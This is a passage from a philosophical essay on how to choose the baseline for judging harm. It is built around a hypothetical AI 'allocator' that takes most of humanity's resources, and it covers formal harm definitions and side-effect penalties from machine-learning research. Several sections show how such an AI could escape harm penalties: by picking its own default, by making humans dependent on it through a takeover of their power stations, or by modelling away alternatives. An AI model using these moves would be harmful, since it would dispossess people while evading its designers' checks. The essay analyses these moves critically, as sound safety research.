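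The account can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose Alexandra kicks Brianna less hard and sings her a much nicer song, which she would have sung anyway. The kick lowers Brianna's well-being by 4 points and the song raises it by 10. Brianna is 6 points better off than if Alexandra had done nothing to her, so the account implies that the *kick* does her no harm. A matching account of benefit would even count the kick as a benefit.

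The problem with "doing nothing" is that it removes everything the agent does in the period, including acts nobody was asking about. A defender could reply that Alexander performs only one action, singing-while-kicking. Johansson and Risberg think this is a strange view of actions, and it rules out saying that he did one harmful thing and one harmless thing.

They also reject several revised definitions. One of them defines when a person, rather than an act, harms someone. It compares the victim's situation with one where that person had done nothing to them. This gives the right answer about Alexander, who harms Brian, but it implies that Alexandra does not harm Brianna, even though she kicked her. Johansson and Risberg think that harming someone is the same as doing something that harms them, because it makes no sense to tell a person that nothing they did harmed you but that they harmed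 you anyway.

Another revision compares an act with a case where the agent neither does it nor does anything *instead*. This seems to fix the problem, since Alexander might still kick Brian if he neither sang nor replaced the song with anything. But he might be showing off his multitasking, and want to kick Brian only while singing or talking to him. Then he would not kick Brian if he neither sang nor did anything in its place, so the song again counts as a harm because of an odd fact about what Alexander enjoys.

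A third possible definition compares the agent doing *only* the act in question with the agent doing nothing. Singing alone is better for Brian than doing nothing, and kicking alone is worse for Brianna than doing nothing, so this definition gives the right answer in both original cases. Johansson and Risberg object with a case involving two chemicals that together give a person enormous pleasure, though either one alone causes enormous pain. Alexandria injects both into Brianne at the same moment. Injecting only the first would have been worse for Brianne than doing nothing, so the definition counts the first injection as a harm, and likewise the second. Yet Brianne is delighted, and would have been in agony if Alexandria had left either one out.

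The most modest revision applies the test to the agent's *total effect* on someone rather than to separate acts. Johansson and Risberg find this plausible but disappointing as a theory, because the debate is about what makes a particular event harmful, and they think the harmfulness of a total effect depends on the harmfulness of the events that make it up. But the revision is enough for the humans in the three-option case. The allocator did nothing else for them that could play the role of the song, so its total effect was to reduce 100 units to 1, whatever else it had planned.

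Johansson and Risberg point out that the counterfactual comparative account easily handles all their cases. This is true of the cases as they describe them, but it depends on what the agent would otherwise have done. Suppose Alexandra would have sung only if she could also kick. Without the kick, Brianna would have had no song and been worse off, so the account implies that the kick benefits her. An agent can bring about this result just by refusing to do the nice thing separately.

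### When humans end up ten times richer

An allocator could make a much better argument than the one in the three-option case by comparing what humans receive with what they would have had without the AI. Suppose AI raises total wealth to 10 million units, and humans, who used to hold 100, receive 0.01% of it, as in Shulman and Bostrom's policy (C). That gives them 1,000 units. If they would still have had only 100 without the AI, its total effect on them is a gain of 900.

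Even when the comparison is with doing nothing, the allocator has to show that humans would have stayed at 100, because this baseline includes whatever people would have made of their resources if left alone. If they would have built up 5,000 units by the same date, the allocator has left them 4,000 worse off, even though they now have 1,000, ten times what they had when it arrived. Nobody could know with much confidence what people would have built up over centuries.

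Even if humans really would have stayed at 100, it still matters how the allocator made the new wealth. Suppose it used resources that belonged to nobody, such as metal from distant asteroids, gave humans 1,000 units of the proceeds, and also confiscated their original 100. Without the confiscation they would have had 1,100, so producing and sharing the wealth benefited them by 1,000 and the taking harmed them by 100. This case has the same structure as Alexandra's kick and song. The do-nothing account, applied to the confiscation alone, compares the 1,000 units humans have with the 100 they would have had if the allocator had done nothing. It therefore counts the theft as a benefit of 900, which is absurd. Humans can be grateful for the gift and still want their property back. As Johansson and Risberg say, one person can, without contradiction, harm and benefit another at the same time by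 different acts.

The allocator might answer that it would have given humans none of the new wealth if it had not been able to take the 100 units. On the counterfactual comparative account, this would make the confiscation a benefit. But nothing forced the allocator to link the gift to the confiscation. It had 10 million units and could have shared the same 1,000 without taking anything humans already had, so the alternative in which they receive nothing would be one the allocator had created too.

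The case is different if the allocator *needed* the original 100 units to produce anything, perhaps because they were the only land and metal available for the first factories. It then could not have made the gift without the taking, just as one can't give Brianne the pleasure with only one of the chemicals. If humans would otherwise have stayed at 100, it is hard to find a harm in the final amounts. They may still object that nobody asked them, or that they supplied all the starting material and got one ten-thousandth of the result. The allocator could double their share by giving up another 0.01% of the total. But withholding those units is no worse for humans than doing nothing, so the do-nothing account does not count it as a harm, and the complaint would have to be about consent or fair division.

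### Worse off than before

All of these comparisons depend on claims about what would have happened, which an agent can often influence and others can rarely check. A *historical baseline* avoids such claims by comparing people's situation with what it was before. In the three-option case, humans fell from 100 units to 1, so the allocator harmed them. In the Monday and Tuesday case, halting the process left them with the 1 unit they had just before, so by this test it did not benefit them even slightly.

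The simplest version fails for the dying patient, who gets worse despite good treatment. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends a version that adds causation, in which an event harms people if and only if it *causes* them to be worse off than before. The illness, not the treatment, causes the patient's decline, so the doctor did not harm the patient.

Immerman objects to causal versions with another case, in which he pushes you out of the way of a distracted driver. You were fine a moment ago, and now you have a bleeding knee that he caused, but overall he has obviously helped you. Zhou has a partial answer, because his definition covers harm in some respect, and a bleeding knee is surely that. The overall effect is harder to work out. You were alive both before and after the push, so a comparison with the past doesn't count your survival as a gain. To credit Immerman with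 saving you, one has to consider what the car would have done.

In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, Perry (2003) argues for the historical comparison with the case of a careless taxi driver who has an accident that breaks a passenger's leg. The passenger therefore misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board. He would have died if the driver had been careful, so on the counterfactual test the driver did him no harm. Joel Feinberg, whose counterfactual test Perry is criticizing, conceded that common sense seems to disagree. The historical test explains why, since the leg was whole before the accident and broken after it. Perry still thinks courts should often use counterfactuals to set compensation, even though he considers harm itself historical.

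The historical test doesn't count lost opportunities as harm. In an example of Feinberg's, kidnappers stop a model from entering the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. She is no poorer than before, so by the historical test they haven't harmed her, though Feinberg thinks they have. The enriched humans could be in the same position. They went from 100 units to 1,000, so by this test they weren't harmed, even if they would have reached a million on their own.

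Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* adds a second condition, so people are harmed if they are worse off *or* badly off. This would cover humans whom an AI keeps alive in a miserable shelter, even if their ancestors lived in something worse. It does not count people as harmed if they are comfortable but could have had far more.

In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge rejects comparison with the past as a defence against the charge of harm. He is replying to Mathias Risse, who argues that the global order does not harm the poor because human well-being has improved so much over the last few centuries. Pogge imagines someone defending American slavery in 1845 on the grounds that a shrinking proportion of the population was enslaved, that slaves were eating better, and that whipping and the splitting up of families were becoming rarer. Even if all this were true, it would not weaken the slaves'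 claim to freedom. They were complaining about being enslaved in 1845, when the country could have freed them, and pointing to worse conditions in 1820 would not answer that complaint.

Pogge also imagines a world whose inhabitants have just sprung into existence. The powerful immediately set up rules that give them most of the income and leave everyone else without secure access to basic necessities. Nobody is worse off than before, because nobody existed before. But the poor clearly have a stronger claim to the extra 1% of income they need than the powerful have to take 80% instead of 79%. Pogge says that people who find this less obvious about the real world must be assuming that history makes the difference.

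This is a strong reply to an allocator that offers "ten times richer than before" as a complete defence, but it doesn't establish that the allocator harmed anyone. Pogge's baseline is how people would fare under just institutions. To keep his argument widely acceptable, he asks only that institutions secure human rights as far as is reasonably possible. Humans with 1,000 units may have plenty of food, medicine and housing. To count them as harmed relative to Pogge's baseline, we would need a more demanding theory of justice, which the allocator could dispute. Immerman would add that this again makes harm depend on obligation.

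### Beings who would not otherwise exist

People and machines that an agent creates have no earlier state either, and they would never have existed if the agent had done nothing. The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case of this kind, which Jean Kazez retells in the blog post *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010). A couple who want a $50,000 yacht agree to produce a child as a slave for an evil man, under a contract they cannot revoke. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The child's life is worth living, and he doesn't wish he had never been born, although a free life would have been much better.

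If the couple had done nothing, the child would not have existed. It is therefore hard to say that creating him left him worse off, and the couple could claim to have given him everything he has. Philosophers call this the *nonidentity problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes it as a clash of intuitions. Giving someone a flawed life that is still worth having seems not to be bad for them if they could not have had a better one, yet in cases like this it seems wrong.

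The allocator's position would gradually improve. The people alive when it takes 99 of the 100 units lose something. But a change that large affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations no one alive would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, none of them could say the original taking had left them worse off. They could still complain about what the allocator was doing to them now, such as keeping resources from them by force.

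The distinction between creating a being and how it is later treated also matters when humans use this excuse against AI systems. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) describes a robot with a mind like a human's that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects, the owner calls it an ingrate that should be thankful for the time it has had. This is the allocator's argument with the roles reversed, since the robot would have had nothing without its owner.

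They compare this with a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose child lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep supporting him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They explain that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to pay until he was 18, and that eight happy years are better than none.

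The do-nothing account has trouble explaining how Ana and Vijay harm the boy. Their conduct as a whole leaves him better off than if they had done nothing, because then he would never have lived. Looking only at his ninth birthday may not help. If nobody else would have fed him, doing nothing would have meant letting him starve, and a painless death could count as a benefit by comparison. Immerman could still condemn them, as he condemns the dog's owner, for failing in a duty they took on. That is the right reason to condemn them, but a theory of harm should also count killing a healthy nine-year-old as harming him.

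Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that a created being does not owe its creator for its existence. Deciding to have a child makes the parent responsible for the child, and they think that creating an AI with human-like consciousness and expectations for its future would be about as serious and irrevocable. They are less sure about a steer that has a good life on a ranch and would never have existed if the rancher had not planned to eat it. But they argue that the creators of a human-like AI owe it *more* than strangers do, especially if the creators can choose how happy it will normally be. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel 2024) extends the idea to artificial life in general, comparing a creator's obligations to those of a parent or pet owner. By the same reasoning, an allocator that raised new generations of humans in a shelter would owe them more for having brought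 them into existence.

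## How do formal definitions of harm for machines set the comparison?

People can argue about harm without saying exactly what they are comparing, but a machine that is supposed to avoid harm has to compute the comparison, so someone has to specify it. Two definitions of harm that do this appeared at the same machine-learning conference in 2022. A few years earlier, researchers had started to penalise learning systems for side effects, which also requires specifying a comparison. All of this work dealt with cases like drugs, self-driving cars and broken vases, not an allocator, but the three-option case is simple enough to test each proposal on.

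### A default action

*Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments save 80%, so an algorithm that uses only survival rates rates them equally. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. Half of the people treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

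To pick out that 10%, the definition compares each patient's outcome with what would have happened if the agent had taken a *default action*, in this case giving no treatment:

harm = max(0, well-being under the default action − actual well-being)

The "max" sets the harm to zero if the act left the person better off. When chance is involved, the formula averages over everything that might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Benefit is calculated by reversing the subtraction.

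Richens and colleagues present this as a version of the counterfactual comparative account, but the default action is a real change, because the person applying the definition names the alternative, whatever the agent would really have done. In the three-option case, the allocator leaves humans 1 unit, and there are three candidates:

| Default action | Humans would have had | Harm of leaving 1 unit | Benefit of leaving 1 unit |
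|---|---|---|---|
| Take all | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave a little | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave humans alone | 100 | 99 | 0 |

The formula gives no reason to choose one row over another, but the choice matters in practice once a machine acts on the result. Richens and colleagues propose that a harm-averse agent should subtract harm, multiplied by some weight, from the value of whatever else it is trying to achieve for people. Suppose an allocator values only its own units, and its designers subtract 10 points for each unit of harm to humans. If the default is leaving humans alone, taking all scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, leaving a little scores 99 − 990 = −891, and leaving humans alone scores 0, so the allocator leaves them alone. If the default is taking all, no option can leave humans worse off than the default, so the allocator takes everything, and would do so even if the designers raised the weight to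 a million.

Richens and colleagues give examples of how to choose the default, but no rule. They compare a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. For an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment, the default is to leave the investment as it is. An allocator with access to humans' 100 units looks rather like that assistant, so its default would be to leave the units alone. But the allocator might prefer the comparison with standard practice, especially if its own standard practice is to leave humans 1 unit.

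That would put it in the middle row of the table, where the harm is 0 because the act and the default are the same. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern raise this problem in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, which gives the other 2022 definition. In their example, a doctor prescribes the recommended drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives a harm of 0, which is plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only something to compare with, so an act can match the default and still be harmful, and one can always compare the prescription with giving no drug. The reply is fair, but the formula works with any default, so people who object to the allocator's default have to make their own argument against it.

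### What later work changes

*Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a paper with almost the same title, objects that the definition depends on pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together, since a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. It also objects that ranking options by counterfactual harm can produce a cycle. Suppose three people could receive (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) or (1, 2, 3) units. Moving from the first division to the second leaves two of the three worse off, as does moving from the second to the third or from the third back to the first. If we measure harm by the number of people who lose, each division is more harmful than the one before it.

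One reason to measure every option against a single fixed default is that it would break the circle, but this doesn't tell us which default to use. The paper instead proposes "interventionist harm", which uses only the expected outcome of each option taken separately. Ordinary experiments can measure those outcomes, but both treatments above have an expected survival rate of 80%, so this measure would miss the difference that doctors care about.

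*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions without using a single default. It counts people as harmed if they would do worse under the action that is better on average. This is a sensible test for a new drug. But if the two actions are leaving humans a little and taking everything, every human does at least as well under the first, so nobody counts as harmed.

Even with a good default, there can be disagreement about what it would have led to. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of a decision relative to a baseline decision, using the AI system's own internal model of the world. Suppose everyone accepts that the default is leaving humans alone, but the allocator's model predicts that humans would have squandered 95 of their 100 units. The allocator would then calculate that leaving them 1 unit instead of 5 does a harm of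 only 4.

### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* instead of a default action. This is a level of well-being, and nobody who reaches it counts as harmed. Their definition has three conditions:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. There is an alternative act such that doing this act *rather than* that one caused the person's outcome rather than a better one.
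3. The person would not in fact have ended up worse off under that alternative.

An act that meets the first two conditions harms the person. If it also meets the third for the same alternative, it *strictly* harms them. The two can differ because the second condition uses "caused" in a technical sense that lets us hold some facts fixed while changing the act. In Bradley's example of Batman and the cannonball, if we remove the heart attack but hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman survives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

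If the default level in the three-option case is what humans can do with 100 units, leaving them 1 unit meets all three conditions when the alternative is leaving them alone. If the default level is what they can do with 1 unit or none, the first condition fails, so the allocator counts as having done no harm, whatever else it could have done.

Beckers and colleagues say they have no general method for choosing this level. They think reasonable people can disagree about it, and they consider it an advantage that the definition shows where the disagreement lies. In one of their examples, Batman decides not to tip a waiter. He harms the waiter in the United States, where the default would include the tip because waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them. He doesn't harm the waiter in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

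A default based on expectations works well for tips because one stingy customer can't change a country's customs, but an allocator might be able to change what humans expect. If it left them 1 unit a year for a century, they would probably come to expect 1 unit. The default would then fall to 1, and the allocator would no longer count as harming anyone, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

### Does preventing something worse excuse the allocator?

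The third condition is meant for agents that cause a bad outcome while preventing a worse one, as the allocator says it has done. Beckers and colleagues test it on a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on the highway. The manufacturer assumes that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to react to an alert, but the cars will collide in 8. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though a collision would have injured him more severely.

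The manufacturer programmed the car with only two options in such a situation, to do nothing or to hit the fence. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the first two conditions hold. The second holds because we keep fixed the fact that the collision did not happen, so Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not hit the fence. The third condition fails because Bob would actually have been worse off if the car had done nothing. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that its policy was justified.

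Bob says he could have swerved around the stationary car if the system had alerted him, so he wants the model to include a third option, alerting the driver. If he could have swerved, the third condition holds for that option and the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't say who is right, because their aim is to show exactly what the two sides disagree about.

An allocator can copy the manufacturer's model by describing itself as having one switch, marked "leave a little", and saying that it takes everything when the switch is off. Leaving a little then counts as harm, because humans would have 100 units if we turned off the switch while holding fixed that the full taking did not happen. But it isn't strict harm, because humans would actually have had 0 with the switch off. If the model also includes the option of leaving humans alone, the allocator loses this excuse, because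 humans have 1 unit and would have had 100 under that option.

Bob's driving is open to doubt, but the three-option case stipulates that the allocator could leave humans alone, so a model without that option is false. The harder case is an allocator that made the two-option model true by disabling its own ability to leave humans alone. The car manufacturer did something similar when it left the alert out of the program. The definition can still be applied to that earlier decision, but only if someone thinks to ask about it.

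### Three baselines for side effects

In older work on side effects, researchers try to prevent damage without listing every kind in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that breaks a vase while taking the shortest route across a room, because nobody had thought to tell it about vases. They propose subtracting a penalty from the robot's reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from a baseline, and they compare three baselines.

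The first baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. This goes wrong when the world changes for reasons other than the agent's actions. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Under two of the three penalties tested, the agent took the dish off the belt so that the person couldn't eat it. An allocator with this baseline might similarly stop humans from spending their own units.

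The second baseline is *inaction from the start*, the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. The sushi is now safe, but this baseline causes a problem in another example, where the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Since the vase breaks in the comparison world, the agent continues to be penalized while the vase is intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An allocator that had raised humans from 100 units to 150 could have the same reason to take the extra 50 back.

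Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore introduced a baseline called *inaction from the current step*, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing now, given everything it has already done. A penalty measured against this baseline counts each change only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its good deeds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline after rejecting the other two for much the same reasons, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' penalty.

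However, the third baseline depends on the agent's past, and Krakovna and colleagues note the danger of this in their conclusions. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The passengers' coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

An allocator could put humans on a winding road. Suppose it first takes over their power stations. They still have 100 units, but they forget how to run the stations, and if the allocator stopped work they would end up with nothing. It then takes 99 units while keeping the power on. If the penalty is simply the number of units by which humans fall short of the baseline, it works out as follows:

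| Baseline | Comparison for the takeover | Penalty for the takeover | Comparison for taking 99 | Penalty for taking 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Inaction from the start | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Inaction from the current step | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the third baseline, the allocator receives no penalty for taking 99 units. It could also turn off the power without a penalty, since this rule never penalizes doing nothing.

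Both groups knew that comparing one moment with the next misses delayed effects, so both suggest looking ahead. After each act, the program predicts what would follow if the agent then did nothing more, and compares this with what would have followed without the act. The takeover now carries a penalty of 100, because humans would lose everything if the allocator took over the stations and then stopped. But the later taking still carries no penalty, because humans would have 0 either way once the allocator stopped. The allocator receives the whole penalty before it has taken a single unit, and the penalty is the same whether it then robs humans or serves them faithfully. If it values the power stations at 100 points, the penalty gives it no further reason to hold back.

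Turner and colleagues measure how well an agent could pursue a set of extra goals that it isn't actually pursuing, and penalise any act that changes this ability. In small simulated worlds, this prevented a range of side effects even with randomly generated goals, and as few as five goals were enough in one test. They penalise increases in ability as well as decreases, partly so that an agent has no incentive to avoid being shut down. This should discourage an allocator from taking 99 units, which would greatly increase what it could do. But *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that this method protects the agent's own options, so what humans lose matters only if it changes what the agent could achieve. The paper instead limits harm to the recipient of care first, and allows other objectives to operate only within that limit.

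### Who should set the default?

The allocator is the worst candidate to supply the default, because the default would then be part of what we are judging. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar argument in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* about the beliefs used to evaluate an AI system. They say it makes little sense to judge a system by beliefs that are part of it, so they use the designer's beliefs instead.

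Their own comparison starts from the *baseline value*, which is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. They also define an *orthogonal value*, roughly the value of a world arranged without regard to what people want, and measure how far an outcome has fallen from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. The allocator's plans are not part of this comparison. If we treat units as value and set the baseline at 100 and the orthogonal value at 0, leaving humans 1 unit is 99% of the way to catastrophe.

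Unlike the starting state, this baseline includes what humans would have achieved later. In a toy example where the baseline value is about 7.8, roughly 4.1 comes from the state humans have already reached and 3.7 from later improvements.

A contract could also settle the default. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI agents' actions, measures a side effect against an act the contract identifies as doing nothing. The contract also lists which parts of the world count, such as financial ledgers, databases and legal commitments. This works if both sides agree in advance and either can walk away. Once an allocator controls nearly everything, it could insist on a contract that names taking everything as the default.

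Another possible default is handing the decision to a person. Marklund and colleagues mention a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that applies when an agent can delegate to a human at every step, and compares the agent with one that always does. On the winding road, the agent would be compared with a driver who hands the wheel to someone else instead of letting go of it. This is a better comparison than a crash as long as the human can still take over, but the people in the power-station case no longer can.

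Designers can and should forbid an allocator from editing the line of code that specifies the default. But the allocator can still change what the default would lead to, as it does when it takes over the power stations. To prevent this, designers would also have to fix the date of the comparison, so that "doing nothing" always means doing nothing from a time before the allocator arrived.

The comparison also depends on which AI system's arrival it starts from. Marklund and colleagues start from the state of the world when the agent becomes available, which works for a single agent. But suppose ten AI systems replace one another in turn, and each takes a tenth of what humans have when it arrives. Measured from its own arrival, each system causes only a 10% loss, but together they leave humans with about 35 of their original 100 units. Starting the comparison before the first system arrives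 would count the whole loss. However, the longer the series runs, the more that comparison depends on guesses about how humans would have done without AI, and the AI systems may be the only ones able to guess well.

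## May an agent treat its own choice as a fixed fact?

A kidnapper can argue to a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that he won't return their child unless they pay him, and that they should therefore pay. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991) uses this example to show that an argument that is good advice from one person can be disgraceful from another.

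A police negotiator could put the argument to the parents too. Paying ransoms encourages kidnapping, but with so much at stake it would often be sensible advice. When the kidnapper gives the argument, the premises are just as true and the conclusion follows just as well. He may even be doing the parents a favour, because they need to know how to get their child back. Cohen thinks he should still be ashamed to say it, because he alone makes the second premise true. The parents can ask anyone who gives the argument how they know that the child won't come home without a ransom. They can also ask the kidnapper why he won't return the child without one, and he has no decent answer.

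The parents have to treat the kidnapper's intention as a fact about their situation, but he can't do the same, because he can change it. Cohen imagines a kidnapper who apologises and explains that, unfortunately, the fact is that he won't release the child without the money. Unless he is making a macabre joke, he has lost touch with his own intentions.

Step 1 of the allocator's argument, that humans would otherwise have had nothing, is the same kind of premise. Humans deciding whether to accept their 1 unit can treat this premise as a fact, and a human adviser might well tell them to accept. But the allocator is the one that would take everything, so it owes them a reason for doing so.

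Cohen's point doesn't refute steps 2 to 5, which are about harm and benefit and don't recommend anything. On the counterfactual comparative account, a kidnapper who returns a child for £5,000 benefits the parents by returning her if he would otherwise have kept her. Cohen's point applies when the allocator uses the benefit to defend what it did.

### The interpersonal test

Cohen was mainly interested in tax. In 1988 Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's chancellor, cut Britain's top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. One defence of the cut was that inequality is justified if it makes the worst-off better off, and that talented people produce more when the rate is 40%, which helps the poor. Cohen grants for the sake of argument that they would produce less at 60%, but says this would be because they chose to work less.

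Cohen calls a justification *comprehensive* only if the behaviour it predicts is also justified. "We should do A because they will do B" may give us a good reason to do A, but it doesn't justify A comprehensively unless they are justified in doing B. Cohen checks this with the *interpersonal test*, which asks whether the argument still works as a justification when any member of society gives it to any other. He is interested in arguments that fail when the speakers are the people who would do B, because they, unlike other speakers, have to explain why they would do it.

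His tax case has the same structure as the three-option case:

| For the people at the bottom | Talented rich people | The allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Work as hard as now at 60% tax | Leaves humans alone (100) |
| Second best | Work as hard as now at 40% tax | Leaves a little (1) |
| Worst | Work less at 60% tax | Takes all (0) |

Both arguments compare the middle row with the bottom one and leave out the top row, which the speakers could bring about themselves.

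To test the allocator's argument, we need a version that recommends something. One version is that humans should have something rather than nothing, and they will have nothing unless they settle for 1 unit, so they should settle for 1 unit. One human could say this to another without embarrassment. But if the allocator says it, humans can ask why it would otherwise take everything. It can't reply that the division is necessary to save them from destitution, because the allocator itself makes it necessary. Without some other answer, its argument fails the test.

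It would also be odd for the allocator to believe the first premise sincerely. The more it thought that humans should have something, the less willing it should be to leave them with nothing. Cohen gives the example of the kidnappers in the film *Ruthless People*, who are outraged that a husband doesn't want to pay for his wife's release. A kidnapper can avoid this inconsistency by saying only that parents should pay to retrieve kidnapped children, and the allocator could avoid it by saying only that humans should take the best deal they can get. But neither would have justified making the best deal such a bad one.

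An allocator might refuse to answer. Cohen says that people who don't think they owe others a justification are asking to be treated like "a set of Martians", whose behaviour it is wise to predict but pointless to discuss. In his May 1991 lectures, he used an example then in the news. Moscow's generals might tell the leaders of the Lithuanian independence movement to give up because, if they persist, the army will intervene and there will be widespread bloodshed. If the generals refuse to say why they would intervene, they are no longer trying to justify themselves to the Lithuanians. The Athenians at Melos did much the same when they declined to argue that they were in the right.

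An AI system might say that it and humans don't belong to any community whose members owe one another such answers. Cohen's test can't settle whether that is true, and he leaves open how far such a community should extend. But a system that says this has given up on defending itself to humans and is only telling them what it will do.

The parents may still have good reason to pay, and humans may have good reason to accept their unit. Cohen thinks that paying a kidnapper can be the right way to limit the damage, and that poor people may reasonably vote for low taxes on the rich if they themselves will be better off. They can say that it is reasonable *for them* to accept without saying that the proposal itself is reasonable. He adds that refusing need not be irrational, since strikers often hold out longer than the extra wages would justify. Humans who would starve without their unit will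 presumably take it, but their sensible choice wouldn't show that the allocator had treated them properly.

Cohen also suggests looking at how the options became so limited. The further back we trace them, he says, the more we find "open possibilities that were closed by human choice", and the harder it becomes to find inequalities that don't harm the badly off. Suppose a public health service gives better care to patients who pay high fees, and spends some of the money to raise standards for everyone. This helps poor patients, but only because other people already have much more money than they do, and nobody has shown that the poor benefit from that earlier inequality.

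For the same reason, it matters how an allocator came to have so few options. Suppose it truthfully says that it can no longer leave humans with 100 units because it has already turned 99 of them into computers. Humans can then ask about its decision to build the computers. Cohen doesn't say how far back to go, and if we go back far enough, somebody long dead has closed off almost every option. But an allocator has to answer only for the options it closed off itself.

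### Which replies could an allocator borrow?

Cohen's use of the test against high pay is controversial, and some of the replies to it are good. An allocator might hope to use those replies too.

One reply is that the rich *can't* work as hard for less money. Cohen thinks this is mostly false, but he admits he hasn't disproved it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had objected that some people can do their best only with a particular incentive, like a runner who needs competition to run his fastest. But Cohen excludes an inability that comes only from being used to high pay or from believing one has a right to it, because the argument is supposed to justify that pay.

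An AI allocator that can stop at exactly 99 units seems to have a lot of self-control. It could say that its training left it unable to leave humans alone, but a strong tendency to take things is different from an inability to stop. If it really were unable to stop, it would not be in the three-option case. Humans would have to deal with it as they deal with a flood, and direct their questions to whoever trained it.

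Another reply is that people may give their own interests some extra weight, even if others do worse as a result. Scheffler calls this an *agent-centred prerogative*. Cohen accepts this prerogative but doubts that it could justify the gap between rich and poor in Britain at the time. It seems even less likely to justify taking 99% of what other people have. Without other limits, it would also permit theft whenever the thief wanted something nearly as much as its owner did. So the prerogative presumably covers only what agents do with their own time and property, which would exclude the 100 units because they belonged to humans.

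The rich might also say that the poor would do the same in their place. Cohen answers that a slave need not be impressed when a master says this. An allocator could point to how humans treat animals, and it might be right that humans with its power would take everything. That would make them hypocrites if they complained, but it wouldn't show that the taking was justified.

The most developed reply appeals to freedom of occupation. Lang (2016) defends it in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, using one of Cohen's own examples. Sarah would most like to be a doctor on £50,000 a year. Her second choice is to be a gardener on £20,000, and her last is to be a doctor on £20,000, though she wouldn't be miserable doing that. The community gains far more from her work as a doctor than as a gardener, even if it has to pay her £50,000. It seems we can't combine equal pay, Sarah's freedom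 to choose her job, and the benefit everyone gets from her working as a doctor.

Cohen thinks we can have all three if Sarah decides to work as a doctor for £20,000 because she believes it is right. Nobody has forced her, and we don't usually complain that the moral rule against murder makes people unfree. Lang replies that this assumes what Cohen needs to show. Everyone accepts the rule against murder, but people dispute whether there is a strict moral rule against unequal pay. One reason to doubt such a rule is that it would take away so much of people's control over their working lives.

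Lang may be right about Sarah, but his argument doesn't help the allocator in the three-option case. If Sarah chooses gardening, her patients lose a doctor but keep everything they own. Taking 99 units from humans isn't a choice of occupation. Cohen himself says that withholding labour differs in major ways from withholding a hostage, and that he doesn't need to treat the rich as morally equivalent to kidnappers. This difference helps the rich a good deal, but it doesn't help the allocator, because taking units from humans is closer to holding a hostage than to withholding labour.

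An AI system that makes new wealth from resources nobody owns could make much better use of Lang's argument. Suppose it would rather do mathematics than run an economy, and agrees to run one only if it keeps 99.99% of what it produces. Its position is then rather like Sarah's. If it has interests of its own, anyone who says it must do the work for less has to explain why it shouldn't have the same freedom she has.

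Cohen's criticism also stops applying if the rich can show that they deserve their high pay or have a right to whatever the market will give them. He rejects those claims, but says that his test doesn't refute them. So an allocator could pass the test by showing that it had a right to the 99 units, but then it wouldn't need to mention that it might have taken 100.

### Professor Procrastinate

The kidnapper is talking to other people, but an agent might also treat its future choices as facts when privately working out what it ought to do. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, often using a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a friend's book, must decide whether to accept an invitation to do so. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. The worst would be for him to accept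 and never write it, because then there would be no review. If he declines, someone else will write a less helpful one. Procrastinate *could* write the review, but he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off.

*Actualists* say that he should decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than accepting. *Possibilists* say that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. They agree on all the facts, including that he is free to write the review and that he won't.

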